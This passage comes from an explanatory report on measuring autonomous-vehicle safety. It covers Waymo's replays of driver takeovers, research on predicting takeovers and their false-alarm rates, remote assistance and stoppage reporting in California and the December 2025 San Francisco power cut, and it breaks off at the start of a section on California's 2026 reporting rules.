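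Real drivers' responses vary, but Schwall and colleagues used a single predicted response for each situation because this was simpler and more transparent. This can bias the totals. If a third of drivers react too slowly in the example above, 30 such takeovers would have led to about 10 collisions, but a model that always uses a 1.0-second reaction time would predict none.

According to Waymo's 2016 filing, its simulator could already create thousands of variations on a single event, with road users moving at slightly different times, speeds and angles. The share of variations that end in contact would give each takeover a probability of contact instead of a yes or no. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilistic outcomes as an alternative but did not use them for their published results.

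Other assumptions depend on judgement. In the wrong-way case, the modellers assumed that the other driver would not react at all, because the driving suggested severe impairment or fatigue. This assumption may well be right, and it makes Waymo's record look worse. But nobody can check it against the real event, because the operator took over.

Errors also grow with time, because the recorded sensor data match the simulated car's surroundings less and less as it moves away from the path the real car took. Replays are therefore most reliable for hazards that would have caused a collision almost immediately. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

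Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary and the company holds the recordings. Waymo also decides which miles to include, though its choices in this study seem fair. It left out most of 2020 because the pandemic had changed traffic, but extended the driverless period to September to include the only collision in that mode. Google's first filing is harder to assess, because the same simulations that produced the 13 contacts also determined which driver takeovers Google reported.

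Replay also cannot find hazards that nobody noticed, and in the 65,000 driverless miles there was no operator whose takeovers Waymo could replay.

### Predicting takeovers from recorded drives

Replay examines takeovers one at a time, while a failure predictor is trained to find patterns across many of them. Researchers cut recordings into short clips, label each clip "failure" if it ends in a takeover and "success" if it does not, and train software to tell them apart. They then test the predictor on clips left out of training. This test measures its detection rate and false-alarm rate, which cannot be calculated from takeover counts alone. A predictor that passes could serve as a new monitor.

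#### BMW's test fleet

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, wrote that no public data on real disengagements were available, so they used three months of recordings from BMW research vehicles. Their predictor used the car's movement and the number of objects the car had detected. It predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. Later that year, in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, they added camera images. Accuracy seven seconds ahead rose above 85%, with false alarms in 20% of the clips that did not end in a takeover.

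The doctoral dissertation *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes the data in more detail. They came from six months of driving on city streets and highways around Munich, always with a safety driver. Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 takeovers and randomly chose 2,549 ten-second clips of undisturbed driving. The clips total about 14 hours. He trained the models on 80% of the data, tuned them on 10%, and tested them on the remaining 10%, or 255 clips of each kind.

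Kuhn trained three predictors and averaged their results:

- One used the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turning. It was right 78.8% of the time.
- Another used the paths that the car planned to drive, and was right 79.6% of the time.
- The third used changes between successive camera images and was right 85.1% of the time.

The average of the three reached 89.1%. Seven seconds before a takeover, it detected 86% of failures, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%.

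Early warning is possible because the car's planned paths change before a takeover. In one clip, the car repeatedly planned to move left but never did. It then dropped the plan, and the human had to take over. On average, the paths planned before takeovers were shorter and more sharply curved than those in undisturbed driving, and the difference was visible ten seconds ahead. The planned paths predicted takeovers better than the car's actual movement did until about three seconds beforehand, when the actual movement became slightly more useful.

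In many of these takeovers, the driver acted before any alarm. If a predictor can detect most of them seven seconds in advance, the warning signs were probably already in the data, and the existing monitor either did not check for them or had too high a threshold. Seven seconds may still be too short for someone who has stopped watching the road. Kuhn cites research in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain control.

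#### Tesla's Autopilot and a second opinion

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) used disagreement between two systems to predict takeovers. They had 420 hours of recordings from 16 Teslas with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. They trained their own neural network to steer from camera images and compared its steering angle with Autopilot's. They predicted a takeover when the difference, added up over one second, exceeded a threshold.

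The recordings contained 6,500 takeovers, initiated by either the driver or Autopilot. With the best threshold, the method predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether one would happen in the next five seconds. This figure may be slightly too high, because Fridman and colleagues defined the takeover period as the five seconds before a takeover and the one second after. During that last second, the driver may already have been steering, so the network's output would have differed from the driver's steering and not Autopilot's.

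The result also did not transfer well to BMW's cars. Kuhn writes that the predictor based on the car's movement outperformed earlier methods, including this one, by more than 25%. The movement-based predictor was right 78.8% of the time, so the earlier methods cannot have scored much above 63% on the BMW recordings. Autopilot was a highway system, while the BMW data included city traffic, where competent drivers may steer differently for many harmless reasons.

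#### Differences from a human driver

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a simple driving model on recordings of people driving in Switzerland. They labelled a failure whenever the model's speed or steering angle differed too much from the human's, rather than using takeovers as labels. They then trained a second model to predict these failures up to two seconds ahead. They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences equally among training the driving model, training the predictor and testing both. The predictor needed its own recordings because the driving model made unusually few mistakes on those it had learned from.

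This method labels every moment, including those in which nobody would have intervened. But the driving model can differ from the human driver without making an error. It failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no planned route to indicate which way the driver would turn. If the driver turned left and the model went straight, both may have driven well.

Hecker and colleagues reported their results as a safety gain over a system that asks the human to take over at regular intervals. The largest gain, 350%, only makes sense if it compares the number of failures that remain. On that reading, a person who drove for the 25% of the time that the predictor rated most difficult would have prevented about 70% of failures under the loosest definition of failure (a difference of at least 10 degrees or 5 kilometres per hour) and about 37% under the strictest (5 degrees or 2 kilometres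 per hour).

| Study | Failure examples | Warning | Share of failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | 6,500 takeovers | Up to 5 seconds | About 90% | About 10% of normal one-second windows |
| Hecker and colleagues | Differences from human driving | Up to 2 seconds | About 37% to 70% | Not given; human drives 25% of the time |
| Kuhn and colleagues, with cameras | BMW takeovers | 7 seconds | Accuracy above 85% | 20% of success clips |
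| Kuhn, with planned paths | 2,549 BMW takeovers | 7 seconds | 86% | Just under 15% of success clips |

For Fridman and colleagues, the table assumes that both kinds of error were equally common, since they reported the average of the two.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

A predictor trained on takeovers learns to predict takeovers, whether or not there was a hazard. Its labels therefore include the errors of human supervision that Zhao and colleagues describe.

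Precautionary takeovers have the larger effect on the detection rate. Kuhn's predictor detected 86% of 255 takeovers, or about 219. Suppose only 51 of the 255 were needed, a fifth, which is close to the share of contacts among Google's 69 takeovers. The 219 could include all 51 needed takeovers, or only 15 of them if the predictor detected all 204 precautionary ones. Its detection rate for real hazards would be 100% in the first case and 29% in the second. The second case is extreme, but precautionary takeovers may well be easier to predict, because drivers tend to make them in situations that look difficult, such as a crowded junction.

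Kuhn's labels also include takeovers that the car's own safety system initiated. If that system raised a false alarm, the clip still counts as a failure, and a predictor that learns to anticipate the false alarm is scored as correct. It would be more informative to score the two kinds of takeover separately, because a high score on the driver's takeovers would suggest that the predictor can catch failures that the safety system misses, while a high score on the car's would partly show that the predictor can imitate that system.

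Overlooked hazards cause the opposite problem. If neither the driver nor the monitor noticed a cyclist, the clip counts as a success, so a predictor is marked correct for ignoring the danger and given a false alarm for detecting it. Such clips are probably too rare to affect the false-alarm rate much. If they made up 1% of the undisturbed driving, they could account for at most one percentage point of Kuhn's 15. They could affect the miss rate much more, because the predictor learns in training to ignore whatever drivers tend to overlook.

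The choice of success clips also matters. Kuhn drew them at random, so they contain a lot of ordinary cruising, while takeovers tend to happen at lower speeds and in turns. The movement-based predictor seems to have learned this difference. The car was going about half as fast in its false alarms as in the success clips it judged correctly, and its mistakes were concentrated in left turns. A harder test would compare takeovers with undisturbed drives through the same junctions at similar speeds. If the score fell sharply, the predictor would mainly have learned to recognise difficult places.

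### False alarms in normal driving

Half of the clips in the BMW test ended in a takeover, but almost none do on the road. With Kuhn's detection rate of 86% and false-alarm rate of 15%, a much smaller share of alarms would therefore be correct on the road than in the test. In the table, each ten-second clip counts as one decision, and takeover rates given per mile are converted using an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour.

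| How often takeovers happen | False alarms per takeover | Share of alarms that precede a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| In every second clip, as in the test | 0.15 | 85% |
| Once an hour | 54 | 1.6% |
| Once every 1,000 miles | 2,160 | 0.04% |
| Once every 19,234 miles (Waymo's reported rate in 2025) | 41,500 | 0.002% |

Neighbouring clips would often belong to the same alarm, so a driver would hear fewer separate warnings than this. But the predictor would still signal a failure for about nine minutes of every undisturbed hour. Drivers would soon ignore it, and a driverless car that stopped at every warning would make little progress.

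The Tesla recordings allow a similar calculation with a real takeover rate. The 6,500 takeovers in 420 hours average about one every four minutes, and the six-second periods around them make up 2.6% of the driving. Fridman and colleagues tested their method on equal numbers of one-second windows from takeover periods and normal driving. If it misclassified 9.6% of each in the full recordings, it would flag about 10 hours of takeover periods and 39 hours of normal driving, so only one flag in five would be right. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a predictor that never raised an alarm would be right 97.4% of the time.

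Fridman and colleagues also tested disagreement between two image-recognition networks on 50,000 pictures with known correct answers. The networks disagreed on 23% of the pictures, and each disagreement was treated as a flag for a possible error by the first network. When an error meant that the first network's best guess was wrong, it made errors on 25% of the pictures. Disagreement caught 58% of these errors, and 62% of the flags were right. When an error meant that the correct answer was not among the network's five best guesses, it made errors on only 8% of the pictures. Disagreement then caught 65% of the errors, but just 22% of the flags were right. The flags were the same in both cases, and they became less reliable mainly because errors were rarer.

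To get down to one false alarm an hour, a developer would have to raise the threshold until Kuhn's predictor flagged no more than one success clip in 360, or 0.28%, instead of nearly 15%. A test with 255 success clips, or 42 minutes of driving, is too small to measure such a low rate. Even if the predictor flagged none of those clips, the true rate could still be about four false alarms an hour.

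A larger test would need only more undisturbed driving, with no new takeovers or labels. By the factor of 3 used earlier, three randomly chosen hours without a false alarm would show a rate below one per hour, and 3,000 such hours would show a rate below one per thousand hours. BMW had recorded six months of test drives, so the researchers could probably have run at least the shorter test on data they already had.

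## Stops, minimal-risk manoeuvres and calls for remote help in driverless fleets

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its alarms leave different evidence from those of a test car. The car may ask a remote worker for advice, stop where it is, or wait for an employee to arrive and drive it away. Companies can log all of these events, but outsiders mostly learn of the ones that held up traffic.

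### From a moment of doubt to a retrieval

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in turn. The car often does this without help. If its confidence is low, it requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

Remote workers who answer a car's call for help generally give guidance or approval and do not steer or brake, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on companies' replies to the senator. The exception is Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. If the connection fails, several companies' cars perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, typically pulling over. As a last resort, company staff, police officers or firefighters move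 the car by hand.

A car can skip steps, so each step needs to be counted separately. A serious fault may lead straight to a minimal-risk manoeuvre, while a car waiting at a junction for remote help has stopped without performing one.

| Step | What a count would measure | Public in California? |
|---|---|---|
| The car resolves the doubt itself | Alarms with no outside effect | No |
| Remote assistance | Requests sent, or requests that a person answered | No, apart from Cruise's rough figures from 2023 |
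| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Manoeuvres, wherever the car comes to rest | No |
| Long stop that needs outside help | Waits above a set duration, whatever the cause | Companies report them to the state, but Waymo claims confidentiality |
| Retrieval by hand | Cars that did not drive on by themselves | As above |

These counts can move in different directions. If a company hires more remote staff, its cars may request help just as often, but long stops become rarer because answers arrive sooner. If the company instead lets its cars make more decisions without remote help, requests fall, but outsiders can't check whether those decisions were good.

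### How often the cars ask for help

Cruise gave unusually specific figures in late 2023, after the October crash that led to it losing its driverless permit. The New York Times had reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban environments, according to Teslarati. Cruise then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

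One session every 4.5 miles is about 220 per thousand miles. That is more than 6,000 times the disengagement rate Cruise reported for 2020, mainly because the threshold for requesting advice is much lower than for a reportable takeover.

Vogt objected that the newspaper's figure counted every remote-help session a car started, including many that the car resolved before a person looked at them. A spokesperson added that cars often requested help before it was certain they would need it. Some of these requests would be false alarms, but they cause little disruption if the car keeps moving during the request.

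Cruise's two figures also suggest roughly how long a session lasted. At an assumed average of 10 miles per hour, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is about 30 to 70 seconds. A person could study the scene in that time, so it seems unlikely that nearly all sessions ended before anyone looked.

Companies have since disclosed less. In February 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff helped the cars, and all seven refused to say. Most did report their average one-way connection delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averages were 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. For a car stopped at a junction, such delays matter much less than the wait for a staff member to become available.

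Staffing limits how much help a fleet can receive. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. A recall in spring 2026 covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). If each agent helps one car at a time, at most 1.8% of that fleet can receive help at once. If only half of the cars are on the road, the limit rises to 3.7% of those. These limits are too high to show whether Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

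A request for help also does not guarantee a safe outcome. The companies assured Markey's office that their systems would reject dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. If the car asked for help because it was unsure about the bus, its alarm was correct but the fallback failed. A count of requests would include this short session without showing that failure.

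### California's stoppage reports

The California Public Utilities Commission (2023), which licenses passenger services, asked Cruise and Waymo that August how many times their driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco, and why. Its staff had already proposed that companies report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. These reports would have been the closest thing to a public log of serious alarms in driverless cars.

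Cruise, Waymo and Zoox opposed the idea, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They pointed out that the state requires cars to have this ability and that using it does not always indicate a problem, and they offered to report only retrievals. San Francisco argued that even a count of all calls for remote help could be useful.

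The Commission settled on something in between, which it named a "stoppage event". An event has to meet three conditions:

- a car operating under a Commission permit has stopped;
- it cannot proceed without outside assistance, which includes remote advice;
- the stop lasts at least 30 seconds for the monthly fleet totals, or two minutes for an individual report.

The two-minute count starts when the car stops, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason such as a red light. For each two-minute event, the company must report the time and place, whether the car blocked a lane or a transit vehicle, whether it carried a passenger, and how the stop ended. The Commission's minimum list has no field for the cause, so even an analyst with the complete files might know where a car stopped and for how long, but not which monitor had raised an alarm.

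The second condition is hard to apply. In a filing to the Commission, Waymo (2026) argued that one cannot always tell whether remote advice was necessary without an expert review of each stop. This is the same unknown as *p*, the share of alarms that were needed, except that here it determines whether an event belongs in the data.

The Commission suspended this condition for the first three months of 2025 to give companies time to set up their systems. During those months, companies had to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. A fall in the count from the first quarter to the second would therefore be weak evidence that the cars had improved.

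Outsiders cannot look for such a fall. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists Waymo's commercial reports from spring 2022 to June 2026, and Waymo claimed confidentiality for parts of each one. The Commission still describes all these claims as under review. Zoox has made similar claims for its recent pilot reports.

Outsiders can still see how much driving takes place. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's monthly totals from August 2023 to December 2025 and found 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. These totals are a good denominator for a stop rate, but outsiders don't have the number of stops, except for a single day in December 2025 that Waymo chose to disclose.

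### What San Francisco could see

San Francisco's agencies have compiled their own record from complaints. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority described emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The California State Assembly quotes the authority's warning that the calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stopped car, and many witnesses would not think of calling 911.

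The reports clustered downtown and on streets with transit or bicycle routes. The cars may have stopped there more often, but a stopped car on a bus route also inconveniences more people, so it may be more likely to be reported. California's DMV learned of such incidents only through social media and the news, so it was no better informed.

A fuller record exists for 20 December 2025, the day of a large power cut in San Francisco. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) runs the city's buses and trams and manages its streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Callers to 311, the city's non-emergency line, reported 32 of them, and 911 callers reported another seven. Fire department leaders reported three,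 and transit operators reported three to the agency's traffic centre.

These figures add up to 45, so at most three of the 42 incidents reached the city through more than one source. Under capture-recapture reasoning, such a small overlap suggests that many incidents went unreported. The four sources are too different for a proper estimate, though, because bus drivers report obstructions to their buses while residents report those on their own streets.

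The agency says it undercounted incidents because it left out general complaints that named no location. It also says traffic controllers mentioned more transit incidents aloud than anyone wrote down, because keeping the buses running took priority. According to the city's files, first responders moved at least four cars, but Waymo knew of only two.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more over roughly the same hours, or 38 for every incident in the city's records. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a quarter of the incidents involved several vehicles and a car stopped in a quiet street may not have bothered anyone. But the city clearly recorded only a small share of the stops the cars logged, even on a day when the cars were hard to miss.

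Company records have different gaps. In a letter to the DMV two days before the power cut, the SFMTA (2025) doubted that companies were good judges of when their cars were interfering with an emergency. It also reported that field staff had taken up to 90 minutes to reach stopped cars, a delay that a count of stops would not show.

### The power cut of December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the area, and every Waymo car approaching one faced the same source of uncertainty. Waymo's filing and the city's records together show the sequence of events.

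| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights begin to fail; Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level and answers slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of incident reports |

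The 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. logged the 1,593 stops, an average of almost two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo had counted stops, not cars.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The transportation authority reports at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage, and the SFMTA had inferred up to 64. Some of these cars were parked out of the way, so the number that blocked traffic until somebody moved them was probably lower.

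A Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and two others obstructed firefighters. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call.

Waymo's cars crossed most dark signals without a long stop. The company reports more than 7,000 such crossings that day, so even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 per 100 crossings. The true figure is probably lower, because Waymo's count of stops may include cars that stood in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo has not published how often the cars asked for confirmation.

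#### How a queue turns alarms into stops

The stops could have multiplied at 5 p.m. without any increase in the cars' uncertainty, simply because requests for help arrived faster than remote workers could answer them. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 18 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 24 arrive, the backlog grows by four cars a minute. After ten minutes, 40 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach a worker. From then on, almost every request produces a reportable stop.

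In this invented example, a one-third increase in alarms raises the number of long stops from a handful to hundreds, although the monitor in each car behaves as before. The number of two-minute stops depends as much on the number of workers as on the monitor. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo described a similar course of events in testimony to the city's supervisors in March 2026, in which cars coped at first and then overloaded the system with remote checks.

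A commentator writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Workers who answer requests in order of arrival may then approve a request from a car that can't move because the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

Waymo has since added an internal warning for sudden surges in requests for remote help, and a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars more context and reduces their requests. Marking a region works much like raising an alarm threshold, since a car there needs less confirmation before it crosses a junction. This should prevent many needless stops, but the stoppage data will not show whether it also leads cars to cross when they should have requested help.

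### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by GDN Online, a traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

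In San Francisco the shared cause was outside the cars, and most of them could drive on once they had an answer. In Wuhan the cause was apparently in Baidu's own system, and the cars could not move. The police statement does not establish whether the hundred alarms there were correct, and a single finding about the cause would settle this for all of them. If a real fault had made driving unsafe, the alarms were correct and the weak point was the fallback, which left cars in traffic lanes. If a faulty signal stopped cars that could have driven on safely, they were all false alarms.

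### Why clusters break a rate

The error ranges used so far, plus or minus twice the square root of the count, assume that events are independent. The 1,593 stops were not, because they came from one power cut and one design decision, to ask for confirmation at dark signals. They provide little more evidence about how often such stops will happen than a single event would, so the range the formula gives, about 1,513 to 1,673, is too narrow.

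Suppose a fleet has four isolated long stops a day, or 1,460 a year, and one power cut adds 1,593. The total is 3,053, and the usual formula gives a range of roughly 2,940 to 3,160 for a similar year. Without a power cut, the next year's total would be about 1,460, and with two power cuts of that size it would be about 4,650. Both totals are far outside the range, although neither the cars nor their monitors have changed.

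If *c* clusters occur at random and each contains *m* stops, the relative uncertainty of the total number of stops is about 1/√*c*. Treating every stop as independent gives 1/√(*cm*). For one cluster of 1,593 stops, the first formula gives 100% and the second 2.5%. The uncertainty is even larger if clusters vary in size.

Assuming that cars get stuck independently also leads to badly wrong forecasts of how many will stop at once. If 829 cars each spent 0.1% of their time stuck, or about a minute and a half a day, and got stuck independently, the chance of ten or more being stuck at any given moment would be about one in 50 million. A city that planned its emergency routes on that basis would not prepare for an evening like the one in San Francisco.

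Companies could avoid both errors by counting causes as well as stops. A useful record would list isolated stops separately from shared-cause events, and give the number of cars and the duration of each event. California's new immobilization report includes some of this information, namely whether several of a company's cars stopped at the same time.

### What a stop reveals about the monitor

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Staying put is the properly cautious response to an unknown object on the hood, but a count of stops does not distinguish it from a stop caused by a rounding error. The SFMTA's 2025 letter describes five or six automated vehicles that stopped close to an overturned car with injured people inside. Stopping may well have been right, but firefighters had to put up barriers because they could not tell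 whether the vehicles would stay still.

Most of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, but they were not necessarily false alarms. A remote worker who approves a crossing judges the junction as it is when they answer, and the pedestrian or fast-moving truck that made the car stop three minutes earlier may have gone by then. To identify the false alarms, engineers would have to review the recording from the moment each car requested help.

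A record with few or no stops also does not mean that the monitor works. The table shows what a count of two-minute stops would contain for each of four kinds of event.

| Event | In the count? | What it says about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A car asks at a dark signal and waits three minutes for approval | Yes | False alarm or correct caution, depending on the junction |
| The same car asks and gets an answer in 20 seconds | No | Exactly the same |
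| A car asks about a school bus and follows wrong advice past it | No | Correct alarm, failed fallback |
| A car drives into floodwater instead of taking another route | No | Miss |

The incident in the last row happened in San Antonio in April 2026 and led to the recall of 3,791 vehicles. A monitor that never raised an alarm would cause none of the stops that the Commission counts, at least until a car crashed or broke down. Pressure to reduce stops therefore favours less sensitive monitors, as pressure to reduce disengagement rates did.

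### Event recorders that separate alarms from takeovers

Rules outside the United States require the car itself to record some of the missing information. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a Level 3 function. It requires a data recorder that stores a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, requests a handover, or starts an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre. The recorder also stores the reason for a handover request, such as a system failure or a planned event, and whether the driver switched off the system with a button or overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating.

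The order of the recorder's entries shows whether an alarm came before the driver acted, which California's initiator column could leave unclear. An analyst could also exclude planned takeover requests, such as those before a motorway exit, because they do not indicate a failure. The recorder also shows when the driver does not respond and the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. California's takeover counts would have omitted these events because no takeover occurred.

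For vehicles with no driver, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers more stages of the fallback process. Its list of recorded events includes requests to a remote operator, the operator's input, the start of a minimal-risk manoeuvre and the vehicle's arrival at a minimal risk condition. With such a log from San Francisco, engineers could have measured the number of alarms separately from the length of the queue for remote help.

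The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities every year, and to report those that need a remedy within a month. Reportable occurrences include driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary, both of which can reveal a miss by the monitor. Newer UN rules for automated driving systems in general also combine on-board recording with in-service reporting.

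Like takeover logs, the recordings do not show which alarms were needed, and they omit undetected hazards unless a collision follows. The rules also do not create a public database of them. The recordings would still give investigators the sequence of alarm, request, manoeuvre and override for each vehicle, which stop counts and city complaints cannot supply.

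## The reports that replaced disengagements in California in 2026

California's disengagement reports ended on 28 April 2026, when new rules for automated vehicles took effect. Companies now report system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and mileage. Some of these reports cover commercial fleets, which the disengagement reports never did. But the new forms have no field for who or what initiated a takeover, which was the best public clue to how monitors performed.

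### Why the DMV dropped disengagements

The California DMV's formal proposal of April 2025 still included disengagement reports for test vehicles. The proposal also defined system failures in its rules for deployment, and companies asked the DMV to use that measure for testing instead of disengagements. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they argued that test drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, so disengagements are a weaker indicator of safety than the other measures. The DMV agreed and wrote that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

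The DMV also described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV's description fits how some companies filed, such as Apple until mid-2018. A clearer definition might have fixed this over-reporting. Ending the reports also ended the record of takeovers in which a driver noticed a real hazard before the monitor did.

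A 2024 bill, Assembly Bill 3061, would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed vehicles, but it did not become law.

The change also left a gap of nearly nine months in routine reporting on test driving. The last disengagement reports cover the year to 30 November 2025, and the California DMV did not require the new monthly reports until 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The DMV may still receive some data from the gap, because a company that applies for a driverless testing permit must list its system failures and hard braking from the previous year.

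### What companies now report

A company's permit determines which reports it files. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

| Report | What triggers an entry | Testing (monthly) | Deployment (quarterly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over in response to a system failure | With a driver | Level 3 |
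| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | The ADS brakes sharply on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour | Both kinds | Not required |
| Mileage | Any driving in autonomous mode | Both kinds | All levels |

During testing, a company with no events must still file a report saying so. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked the DMV to drop these empty reports, but the final rule still requires them. They let readers tell a company that had no events from one whose report is missing, although they would not have shown why Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023.

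### System failure reports

The first report's full name is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" report. A system failure is a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition, which the California State Assembly reproduces in its background paper, includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". The company reports a failure only if someone took over because of it.

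One clause requires companies to report every such system failure, regardless of the outcome a simulation predicts. This closes a loophole in the old reports, which Google once used to leave out some driver takeovers based on simulations. However, a company can still decide that no system failure occurred.

#### Misread scenes

Suppose a test car's software mistakes a stationary grey truck for open road, no alarm sounds, and the driver brakes just in time. The monitor has missed a hazard, but the cameras worked, the computer ran normally, and the software behaved as it was trained to. On a narrow reading, nothing malfunctioned and the company has nothing to report, while on a broad reading, the system's performance was degraded and the company has to report the takeover.

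The form gives some support to the broad reading. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) lists nine causes, including weather, construction and the actions of other road users, which are not malfunctions in themselves. But a company could argue that those codes apply only when the cause led to a malfunction, such as heavy rain disabling a sensor.

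The new report covers only takeovers that respond to system failures, so it may also leave out those prompted by an exit from the ODD. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the marked-up text of the rules, defines fallback as a response to either a system failure or an exit from the ODD, which suggests that the two are different events. If heavy snow takes a car outside its ODD, a correct alarm may therefore go unreported unless the snow has also degraded the system.

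Commenters with very different interests found the definition unclear. Kodiak AI, which develops automated trucks, called it vague and feared that it would bring back disengagement reporting under another name. The SFMTA called it "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old term. Los Angeles's transportation department also asked what a system failure was. Waymo wanted to limit the reports to failures likely to end a trip immediately.

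The California DMV kept the definition, saying that it followed an SAE standard and that Waymo's version would leave out failures that matter for safety but do not end a trip at once. It also told the industry association that companies must report only takeovers in response to "a malfunction or degradation". This excludes courtesy stops and shift changes, but it doesn't settle the case of the grey truck.

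#### False alarms

Some false alarms come from a fault in the monitor itself, like the rounding error behind the Fremont crash. If such a fault shut down the ADS and a driver took over, the company would probably have to report it as a software issue, because a malfunction stopped the automation.

Other false alarms come from a threshold that is too sensitive. The monitor works as its engineers intended, the driving is safe, and the driver takes over only because a chime sounds. A company could say that nothing malfunctioned, or that the alarm stopped the ADS from driving, which fits the definition's wording about inhibited performance.

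Fleet A from the earlier example shows how much this choice matters. The table breaks the fleet's 300 takeovers in 100,000 miles into finer categories. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a sensitive threshold caused all the false alarms.

| Takeover | Number | Reported on a narrow reading | Reported on a broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm about a malfunction | 40 | 40 | 40 |
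| Correct alarm about leaving the ODD | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| False alarm | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Driver notices a malfunction first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Driver notices a misread scene | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Driver takes over without need | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 45 | 220 |

The same fleet could report 0.45 or 2.2 system failures per thousand miles, depending on how broadly it counts them. The narrow count excludes all false alarms, so a monitor that interrupted safe driving every day would look no worse than one that never did. This count also omits 15 of the 20 known misses by the fleet's monitor.

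Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, which leaves them fewer system failures to explain. An application for a driverless permit must state how many occurred in the previous year and describe everything that contributed to each one.

#### Who noticed first

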